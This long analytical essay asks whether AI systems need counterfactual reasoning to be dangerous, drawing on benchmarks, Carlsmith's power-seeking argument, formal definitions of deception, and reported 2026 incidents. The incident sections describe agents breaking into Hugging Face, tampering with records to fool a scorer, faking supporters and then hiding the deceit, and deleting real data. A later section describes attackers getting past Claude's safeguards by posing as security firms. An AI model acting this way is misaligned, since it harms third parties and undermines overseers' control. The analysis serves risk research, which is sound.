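Results for newer models conflict. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 got 50.3 percent on CounterBench even when it reasoned first, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 52.1 percent. But *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6 percent for GPT-5.5, and between 76.7 and 85.7 percent for five other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither paper explains the difference. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which may have lowered the scores, though a reasoning model can still think before answering. A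 model can also score at chance level by giving the same answer every time, as GPT-4o mini did when it got exactly 50 percent on most of Chen and colleagues' question types.

Even the higher figure is poor evidence of reasoning, because Clarke and colleagues' random forest scored 79.1 percent on CounterBench using surface features alone. CounterBench therefore does not settle the dispute over whether models rely on shortcuts, although its made-up names mean that they can't succeed by remembering facts about the world.

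### Open questions and unfamiliar worlds

Outside formal puzzles, people usually ask counterfactual questions without listing the relevant causes. Wang and colleagues collected 220 such questions from websites about popular science, fictional worlds and alternative history. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, identified the causal links in each answer and judged whether the text supported them. It also scored each answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as sticking to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

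| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 |

The most common fault in weak answers was a missing or unsupported causal link. Some also relied on real-world facts that the question had ruled out. For example, an answer about a world without smartphones might depend on people having them. This error appeared in 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30 to 39 percent of the other models'.

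Half of each score depends on whether an answer spells out its causal links, not on whether those links are true, and nobody knows for certain what would have happened without smartphones. The scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5.5 was wrong about a third of the time. The ranking of the six models is fairly trustworthy, because human judges broadly agreed with the automatic scores and a judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked the models in the same order. But Wang and colleagues give no score for people answering the same questions, so the results don't show whether the best model is better or worse than a well-informed person.

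Models may also avoid committing to an answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which models labeled counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92 percent of the time. It scored 20 percent on invalid claims, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo scored 75 percent. This failure looks more like excessive caution than an inability to follow the argument.

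Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Better Think Thrice* that models that do well on reasoning benchmarks have proved brittle on counterfactual questions. They developed an automatic check on whether a model handles a change and its consequences consistently. Discarding answers that failed the check improved performance across several families of models. Filtering can only help if a model already produces better answers some of the time, so part of the problem is reliability.

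These tests cover several leading models from the first half of 2026, but not the strongest models released that September.

### Evidence from inside the models

Pearl's claim that ChatGPT had no causal model is about its internal workings, so test scores can't settle it. Researchers have found some relevant structure inside other models. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its internal activity encoded the position of the pieces, and when the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. The model had built a representation of the board from text-like data and was using it to predict moves.

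In 2025 Anthropic reported a similar experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering Austin. When researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento.

Both experiments are evidence that these systems do more than link words to other words. But an Othello board has no hidden background factors, and state capitals are not causes. Neither experiment shows a model inferring background conditions from an outcome and then reusing them to work out a different outcome, as a causal model in Pearl's sense would allow.

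### Computing the answer with a program

Many AI systems can also write and run programs. In the two-coin example, a few lines of code could carry out Pearl's three steps. But one of those lines has to specify how patients recover, and the program will give opposite answers about the woman depending on whether that line comes from model A or model B. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so whoever writes the program needs to know which model is true.

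A tool also doesn't help if the system describes the problem to it wrongly. Chen and colleagues tested a method in which the model identifies the type of question, extracts the causal graph and passes both to causal-inference software. GPT-4o scored 51.4 percent, slightly worse than it did without the software. They had to rebuild the software from a published description, so their version may partly explain the low score.

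Researchers can also use programs to train models to do the reasoning themselves. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), a program follows the three steps for every set of background factors that fits the facts and lists the possible outcomes. The model gets a reward if its answer is on the list, which is rather generous because an unlikely outcome earns as much as a likely one.

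*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a system built around an AI agent that controls something on a user's behalf. The system estimates what would have happened if the user had made a different request. It replays the agent with the new request and the same random choices, then runs a simulator under hidden conditions inferred from what actually happened. Engineers supply the simulator and the counterfactual procedure, and the language model is used only to generate the agent's behaviour.

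Whether an AI that computes answers in these ways has the ability itself depends on who supplies the causal model. If the AI reads about a new situation, writes suitable equations and runs them, it is fair to say that it can answer the question, just as an accountant who uses a spreadsheet can do sums. If engineers built the simulator, the ability belongs to the AI and the simulator together, and it extends only to situations the simulator covers. The complete system matters more than the language model alone for judging danger, because the complete system is what acts in the world.

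### What is left of the premise

Current AI systems can answer some counterfactual questions. GPT-5.5 answers most firing-squad-style questions correctly, including new ones, and the known shortcuts do not explain its success. Defenders of the argument therefore need a narrower premise than that current systems cannot answer counterfactual questions.

Wang and colleagues' results give some support to the claim that current systems are unreliable when a question is open-ended and nobody has listed the causes. But people are unreliable at such questions too, and without human scores we can't tell whether AI does worse than they do.

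They could instead follow Pearl and say that current systems cannot work out a causal model from raw data, and depend on models that people have already written down. The benchmarks are no evidence against this, because they either supply the causal model or cover subjects that people have written about at length. But if premise 3 changes in this way, premise 2 has to become the claim that a system can outmanoeuvre people only if it can discover causal models for itself. That is much harder to believe, since human planners also take most of their causal knowledge from other people.

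## Would an AI working against people need counterfactual reasoning?

An AI system could gain resources, resist shutdown and deceive people just by predicting the results of its actions. Counterfactual reasoning would help it most after a setback, when it had to work out why a plan had failed or explain away what it had done. In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems and tried to trick a real person, and most of the reasoning quoted from them is about what would happen next. But none of those agents was trying to take lasting control or faced a long struggle with people who knew what it was doing.

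### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a well-known argument that AI systems might deliberately and permanently disempower humanity. It concerns systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
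- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the causal results of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

For these properties to lead to a catastrophe, the system must also have faulty objectives, someone must deploy it, and people must fail to correct it in time. Carlsmith put the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and raised this to more than 10 percent in 2022.

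Agentic planning requires answers to interventional questions, because a planner compares the predicted results of its options. Strategic awareness requires them too, since Carlsmith explains it in terms of what would happen if the system did something, such as trying to stop people from turning it off. The system is making a forecast, not answering a counterfactual question, because it has not acted yet, despite the word "would".

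Whether advanced capability requires counterfactual reasoning depends on the task. If Pearl is right that scientists find new theories by imagining worlds that do not exist, a system might need counterfactual reasoning to outdo the best scientists. But Carlsmith requires only that a system be superior at some powerful set of tasks, and a system could persuade people extremely well just by predicting how they will respond to what it says.

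A system limited to predicting actions could therefore meet all three conditions in principle. A defender of the precondition could reply that no system would acquire a reasonably accurate model of power without learning from its mistakes, and that learning from mistakes requires counterfactual reasoning.

### Sorting hostile conduct by level

The table gives a typical question for each kind of conduct.

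| Conduct | Typical question | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining resources | Will the administrator grant more computing time if the system asks? | Interventional |
| Resisting shutdown | Will the task finish if the system disables the off switch? | Interventional |
| Deceiving | What will this person do if the system tells her the work is done? | Interventional |
| Anticipating blame | What will investigators conclude if the system deletes this file? | Interventional |
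| Learning from a failed attempt | Would the plan have worked with a different message? | Counterfactual |

Gaining resources sometimes takes even less than the table suggests. A trading program can make money from correlations alone, as long as its trades are too small to move prices.

Blame is a less straightforward case because investigators reason counterfactually. Suppose a system deletes a backup to make room for its own files, and a power cut later destroys the original. Investigators will ask whether the data would have survived if the backup had been kept. The system can predict their answer before deleting anything by comparing two forecasts in which a power cut occurs, one with the backup deleted and one with it kept. It could also learn from past cases that people blame whoever deleted the last copy. It would need a counterfactual if it had to defend itself afterwards, for example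 by showing that the same power cut would have destroyed the backup too.

A forecast can often take the place of counterfactual reasoning, even in learning from failure, which looks like the best case for it. Suppose auditors watch an administrator on half of all days, and on those days she refuses every request for computing time. On other days she approves all clear requests and half of the vague ones. A system sends her a vague request, and she refuses it. The probability that auditors were watching is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the probability that she would have approved a clear request instead is 1/3.

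The system doesn't need the counterfactual probability to decide what to do next. If audits occur at random from day to day, a clear request tomorrow has a 1/2 chance of success and a vague one has a 1/4 chance, so the system should write clearly. If the audit lasts all week, the chances are 1/3 and 1/6, and it should still write clearly. In the second case, the forecast for a clear request equals the counterfactual probability because the background conditions haven't changed. The system can still treat the refusal as evidence about the administrator and predict her next answer without calculating whether a clear first request would have succeeded.

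An ideal reasoner could learn everything useful from a failure by tracking every theory about the administrator and adjusting its confidence in each. Real systems can't track every theory, but asking what would have saved the plan lets them find the few changes worth trying with little computation. This could matter a great deal to a system that had only a few attempts.

### What counts as intention and deception

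"Working against people" usually implies doing so on purpose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) formally defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. In its simplest version, an agent that chose action a intended to cause outcome o if another action a′ would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to cause o.

For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

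Ward and colleagues add two refinements:

- *Several reasons.* Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and no single reason would be enough. The definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good. No smaller set may be sufficient, which excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.
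- *Particular circumstances.* A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders into a minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that. The definition therefore guarantees the outcomes only in certain circumstances, and again requires the smallest set that is sufficient.

Under this definition, a robot that fetches coffee can intend to resist shutdown. If nobody were going to switch it off, it could fetch the coffee without resisting, so it resists in order to fetch the coffee. The hypothetical system that disables its off switch because this raises the value of its options from 6 to 9 likewise intends to stay on.

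Deception requires a false belief as well as intention. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), an earlier paper by Ward and three of the same co-authors, defines it as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Formally, S deceives T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the statement, the statement is false, and S does not believe it. T believes a statement if T acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it had observed that the statement was false. Honest mistakes do not count, because the speaker believes what it says.

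*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the idea with a game. S is usually strong but occasionally weak, and T decides whether to attack after seeing S defend or retreat. S's best policy is always to defend, so that it looks strong even when weak, and T's best policy is to attack only if S retreats. If T were certain not to attack, S would be willing to retreat when weak, which would be honest. So S defends with the intention of preventing an attack.

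To call S's behaviour deceptive, an observer has to ask what S would have done if T had been certain not to attack. That question is counterfactual when it is about a single past act. But S can choose its policy without being able to explain its own motives, by answering two interventional questions: will T attack if S defends, and will T attack if S retreats?

A system can learn to mislead people with even less. Suppose a cleaning robot has left a kitchen dirty and can report either that it has finished or that it has not. An honest report earns a reward of 0. A false one earns 1 if the owner doesn't check and −2 if she does. She checks one time in ten, so a false report earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The robot tries both reports, stores the average reward for each, and from then on says it has finished. It has no model of the owner's beliefs. If she checked more than a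 third of the time, it would learn to tell the truth by the same procedure.

The robot misleads its owner even if it can no longer learn, but whether this counts as deception depends on what the observer tests. If the owner were certain to believe that the kitchen was clean, whatever the robot said, both reports would earn 0.7. A robot that was still learning would stop favouring the false one, which suggests that it had been lying to produce her belief. A robot that could no longer learn would keep making the false report, and an observer might conclude that her belief made no difference to it. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test for intention agrees with a definition based on the agent's own model, but the proof relies on strict assumptions, including that the agent adapts optimally to changes.

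### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was mainly responsible, and that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The most detailed evidence about their reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

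OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity exercises, many of which were impossible by mistake. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They shared the aim of getting a passing score on exercises they could not solve. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 21 in helping other agents. An AI model classified the agents' statements, and METR did not have time to check the results closely.

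The agents generally understood that nobody had authorised the attack. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

The agents had also misunderstood how OpenAI would mark their work. They called the scorer "causal" because they believed it would read the record of each run and reject any answer an agent had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks with answers they already had. Expecting the check was a form of anticipating blame. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied were interested in tampering with their records, and in the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people.

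In Pearl's malaria example, someone with a wrong theory takes the wrong precaution and gets ill. These agents also had a wrong theory, and METR did not see them find a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied. They still harmed Hugging Face, which shows that an agent can do a lot of damage even when it fails at its own goal.

Ordinary planning of the form "if we do this" is easy to find in the records. One agent estimated that a risky addition to its final submission had less than a 5 percent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of spoiling its result, so it dropped the idea. Other agents weighed an experiment's value to the group against the loss of their own chance to pass.

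METR's account of why the agents joined the attack includes no quotes of the form "had we done that". Elsewhere, an agent realised that it had added something to its own record that the scorer might count against it, and wrote, "We just poisoned ourselves". This blames a particular setback on a particular act, which is close to a counterfactual judgement. The agent then considered what it could still do about the problem.

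When their computing environments kept restarting unexpectedly, the agents looked for a cause by comparing cases. They first suspected memory errors, but dropped that theory after other agents reported restarts without heavy memory use. They were also overconfident in some later theories that were wrong. The agents learned from these setbacks by gathering more examples, and METR's account does not describe them working out what would have happened in any one case had something been different.

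The absence of explicit counterfactuals is weak evidence. METR studied about 1,300 records, largely with the help of unreliable AI models, and OpenAI limited it to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning. The breach also did not test what a system without counterfactual reasoning can do. About 5 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which does well on formal counterfactual questions, and most of the others ran on a research model of comparable scale.

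### Deception in a British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered on 28 July 2026 that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

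In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

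Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI says deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task", which was to solve a security challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but similar behaviour occurred when the agent had the instructions it needed.

The invented supporters fit Ward and colleagues' definition of intention because they would have served no purpose if the maintainer had been certain to approve the code anyway. To see their value, the agent needed only to predict that he would be more likely to approve code if other people seemed to want it. Its response to the challenge could have rested on a similar prediction, that he would be less suspicious if its earlier activity looked harmless. The agent may also have considered what would have avoided suspicion, but its conduct alone does not show that it did.

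AISI is unsure how far the agent realised that the maintainer was a real person. This matters on a definition based on the agent's own beliefs. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. Similarly, an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise would have intended to deceive a character, though the real maintainer would have been in just as much danger.

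### Testing what an agent believed

Anthropic studied this kind of uncertainty experimentally after finding four other incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Testers had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In another, Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to a real company. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises.

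Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions, although it made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had sometimes responded to signs that its surroundings were real by noting that its next step would work either way. Because that forecast covered both possibilities, the model had no practical need to find out which was true.

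Opus 4.7 responded differently. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

Like the test in Ward and colleagues' definition, these experiments reveal an agent's reasons by changing something and seeing whether its choice changes. Each new run involves fresh random choices, so the experiments measure how often a model in that position would act differently. They do not settle the counterfactual question of whether the original run would have gone differently.

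In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, based on what the models wrote. It now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Measurements of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state or were more confident than that state. The same problem limits what anyone can infer from the Hugging Face records. An agent might compare alternative pasts without writing anything down, or write "had we done that" only because people often do.

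### Opponents who adapt

A defender of the precondition can reply that these incidents were too easy to test it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has described a much harder scenario, reported in Mint. AI systems do something very harmful, such as shutting down American air traffic control for several weeks, and the government tries to take them offline. To prevent this, the systems take over the internet, so the government could stop them only by shutting it down, which would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people.

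Carlsmith stresses that a power-seeking AI, unlike leaking radioactive waste, would actively work against attempts to contain it. But the people containing it would be working against it too, and they would know about it and be changing their methods. In the AISI test, the most serious attempt failed because one maintainer refused, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alarm. According to METR's records, the agents had lost access to Hugging Face by 13 July.

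Against such opponents, the average results of past attempts would quickly go out of date. The case for counterfactual reasoning is strongest when the system has only a few chances, because it would then need to work out why each plan had failed.

However, the system could include its opponents' likely responses in its forecasts, as programs do in chess and Stratego. This is harder outside games, where opponents can do things that nobody has listed in advance. A system with many copies could also replace some counterfactual reasoning with experiments, by having one copy try an action instead of working out what would have happened if another had taken it. The agents in the Hugging Face breach did this when they asked others with little time left to try risky actions and report the results.

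But experiments of this kind are visible, and they become much harder to run once opponents are looking for them. The reply therefore gives a good reason to think that a system would need counterfactual reasoning in practice to win a long, open conflict with competent people. It is less convincing for a system that gained a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. No published experiment appears to compare systems with and without counterfactual reasoning against human opponents who adapt, so how much counterfactual reasoning would help is a matter of judgement.

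## Could people cause a catastrophe with an AI that cannot reason about counterfactuals?

People could in principle cause a catastrophe with an AI that cannot reason about counterfactuals, because they can do that reasoning themselves. No such catastrophe is publicly known. The evidence on how much AI helps attackers is mixed, and it is more worrying when the attackers are skilled groups than when they are beginners.

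### A person who plans and a machine that acts

Carlsmith's argument concerns a machine that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works. But people could cause a catastrophe with a machine that is only highly capable, because they could supply the plans and the strategic judgement themselves.

A modified version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates how people might cause a catastrophe with such an AI. In the original, someone gives a very intelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it decides to turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In the modified version, the machine is superb at technical work but has no strategic judgement, and an ambitious woman uses it to gain power. She breaks her scheme into steps the machine can carry out, and takes over whenever the next move depends on how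 other people will react. She also hides its work from the authorities and runs more copies of it as her power grows. In the end, everyone except her has permanently lost control of the future.

The machine in this story cannot plan strategically at all, so it lacks much more than counterfactual reasoning. If someone can cause a catastrophe with it, they can also do so with an equally skilled system that can plan by predicting the effects of actions but cannot reason about counterfactuals. When part of the scheme fails, the woman can work out for herself what would have prevented the failure.

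Like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, the story shows that such a catastrophe is conceivable, but it is less convincing as a forecast. It depends on a machine built to make paperclips being useful for seizing power, and on one person being able to direct it. In a more realistic version, a state intelligence agency takes her place. Its AI is excellent at breaking into computers and influencing public opinion, and its staff decide when to act and when to hide. The staff would still have to read the AI's reports and make decisions, which would limit how much they could run at once. They would also have to communicate with one another, which would leave evidence for investigators to find.

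Stuxnet is a real example of the same division of labour. This malicious program, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. The program had no understanding of centrifuges, but its makers did, and they built that knowledge into the code after long planning and intelligence work. So a program can do serious physical damage even when only its makers have the causal understanding.

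Stuxnet, however, was far from a catastrophe. It damaged equipment, and even that took the resources of a state. The comparison supports a forecast of catastrophe only if AI greatly reduces the resources such operations require or extends them to much more dangerous targets.

### Tools that work by association

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described an experiment they had prepared for a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons. Urbina worked for a small American company that had a program for designing possible medicines. The program normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic, but the researchers made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. Ekins, one of the four researchers, reproduces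 part of the report in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, and says that the journal removed details even after the researchers had censored themselves.

The program could not reason about counterfactuals and did not need to. It had learned which features of a molecule tend to go with toxicity, which is an associational question.

Associations can be poor guides to action. In the fictional hospital records, for example, a harmful drug looked beneficial. Associations were probably better guides in this case because figures for lethal doses come largely from experiments in which researchers gave substances to animals and recorded the results. The data already included the effects of actions, so the program could predict such effects without a causal model of poisoning. Its predictions could still be badly wrong for molecules unlike any in the data.

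Nobody made the new molecules, so nobody knows how toxic they are. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review, says the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a design program, not that its products would work. In the article *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024), the security specialist Kosal points out that an attacker would still need expertise and materials to make a chemical and handle it safely, which is harder when nobody has studied it before. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) dismissed the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons as unreasonable, since the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. Another 40,000 designs will not help attackers much if a shortage of designs is not what holds them back.

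Biological tools are a greater concern because some diseases spread from person to person, so one release could harm far more people. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, warn that some AI models trained on biological data could help people make pathogens more dangerous. They say most such models pose no substantial risk, but they cite a survey of more than 1,100 models in which fewer than 1.5 percent had any safeguards against misuse.

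Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing a model before anyone builds it if its makers can reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability or plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Their criteria do not include the ability to reason about causes. That seems right, because the training data are a better guide to the danger. These models get worse at tasks involving viruses when developers leave viruses out of the data. A regulator who tested only for counterfactual reasoning would pass a narrow model that lacked it, however dangerous the model's predictions were.

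Predictions on a computer can also fail in the laboratory. Researchers showed that AI-designed protein variants could get past the software companies use to screen DNA orders. They then improved the software. The variants they tested did not work well enough to be useful, but Hanke and colleagues still take the result as a warning because protein design is improving quickly.

NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* describes an exercise with a fictional scenario in which extremists use AI tools to create a virus that kills 60 million people. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, calls the scenario a plausible near-term risk, but the death toll was part of the story, not an estimate of what such tools can do.

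### A trial with beginners

General-purpose language models might help with what narrow tools leave out, such as choosing materials and carrying out procedures. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, they worked alone on tasks representing steps in making a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models without their usual safety filters.

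Access to AI did not increase the number of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4 percent of people with AI and 18.8 percent of those without it would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

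Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

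The trial only compared people with and without AI, so it cannot show whether the models' counterfactual ability mattered. The records suggest more basic problems. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

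These results are somewhat reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but they had only eight weeks and older models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

### When an experiment fails

A tool without causal understanding would be least helpful when something went wrong. Suppose a home brewer asks an AI why her beer did not ferment. A tool limited to associations might advise her to buy an expensive thermometer because successful brewers usually own one. But they may own one because they have brewed for years, and the thermometer may make little difference. A tool limited to predicting the effects of actions would avoid this mistake, because it could forecast how likely the next batch is to ferment if she buys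 a thermometer, uses fresh yeast or cleans the barrel.

She can only work out whether fresh yeast would have saved the batch she has just thrown away by reasoning about counterfactuals, but she may not need to know. A forecast that takes the failure into account will often lead her to the same next step as the counterfactual answer would, as with the administrator who refused a vague request.

She can also make up for a poor tool by experimenting. If there are ten equally likely faults and she tests one each week, she will take 5.5 weeks on average to find the right one. A diagnosis based on causal understanding could narrow the list to two and cut the average to 1.5 weeks, but she can find the fault without it.

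A longer search would require someone planning mass murder to buy more materials and run a greater risk of an accident or arrest. An AI's poor causal understanding therefore gives the public some protection. This protection is weakest against a well-funded group with trained scientists, who can diagnose failures themselves and recognise bad advice.

### Help for skilled attackers

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, has safeguards that block dangerous requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that the model does not reach the threshold for helping to make new ones, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models."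 It also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning give them substantial extra help.

This judgement doesn't show whether counterfactual reasoning mattered, because the thresholds distinguish between kinds of weapon rather than kinds of reasoning. Counterfactual reasoning would probably matter more for new weapons, because someone making one has to find out why the early versions fail, while someone copying a known weapon can rely on what others have learned. The judgement is also Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and it concerns what attackers could do rather than anything they have done.

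Cybersecurity offers better evidence of actual misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They got around Claude's training by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the operation into tasks that each looked innocent.

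Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which stolen data to keep. This division of labour is close to the one in the modified paperclip story, although Claude also did much of the detailed planning.

Again, nobody can tell whether Claude's counterfactual ability mattered. Much of what it did was searching, testing and sorting, which a system can do by predicting what will work and trying it. Anthropic does not describe Claude working out what would have made a failed attempt succeed. Claude was less useful to the attackers because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so they had to check its results.

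The campaign was espionage, which is far less harmful than a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. But they argue that separate evidence is needed to show that a harmful act could lead to a worldwide disaster, and that such a disaster could lead to something humanity could not recover from. The campaign is evidence for the beginning of this chain because it showed that an AI can do most of the work in a real attack while people make the main decisions.

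### Is the person the real threat?

Someone who believes that counterfactual reasoning is necessary for serious danger can accept all of this. In every case of misuse, a person chooses the goal, and people can reason about counterfactuals. On this view, the person is the threat and the AI is a tool, like a gun or a chemistry textbook. The person and the AI together have the supposedly necessary ability, so misuse is not a counterexample.

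If the user's reasoning counts, the claim survives, but every AI system with a competent human user already meets the condition. The claim is then useless for its original purpose, because a government could never use a system's lack of counterfactual reasoning to conclude that it was harmless.

An AI can be a cause of an attack even when a person is to blame, because a harm can have several causes under the "but for" test that courts use. Suppose that 100 groups want to commit mass murder and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If an AI tool raises each group's chance to 3 in 10,000 and gives the same chance to another 200 groups that previously had none, the expected number rises to 300 × 3/10,000 = 0.09 a year, or about one every 11 years. People would be a cause of all these attacks, but about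 eight in nine would not happen without the AI.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why access and cost matter. A finished AI system is cheap to copy, unlike a nuclear weapon, and a general-purpose one can help with many kinds of attack. AI also reduces the need to recruit skilled people who will keep quiet, which has always limited the scale of human conspiracies. The espionage campaign suggests that a few operators can already hand much of the work to AI. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that, at least in mid-2025, AI had not enabled many beginners to do complex laboratory work.

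Whether the threat comes from people or machines still matters for prevention. If the danger comes from users, governments can restrict access to dangerous tools, screen DNA orders and investigate suspects. Making an AI faithfully serve its user would not reduce this danger. Some of these measures have to be in place before developers publish a model for anyone to download, because afterward the developers cannot take it back or see how people use it.

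The planner might also be an AI rather than a person. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says that general-purpose AI agents may soon coordinate several specialised biological tools, plan experiments and interpret the results. The agent could then supply whatever causal reasoning the project needed, even if the tools worked entirely by association. The brief also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into the tools are unlikely to be enough on their own, because agents may bypass them. Testing each part separately for counterfactual reasoning, or for danger, could therefore miss what the parts can do together.

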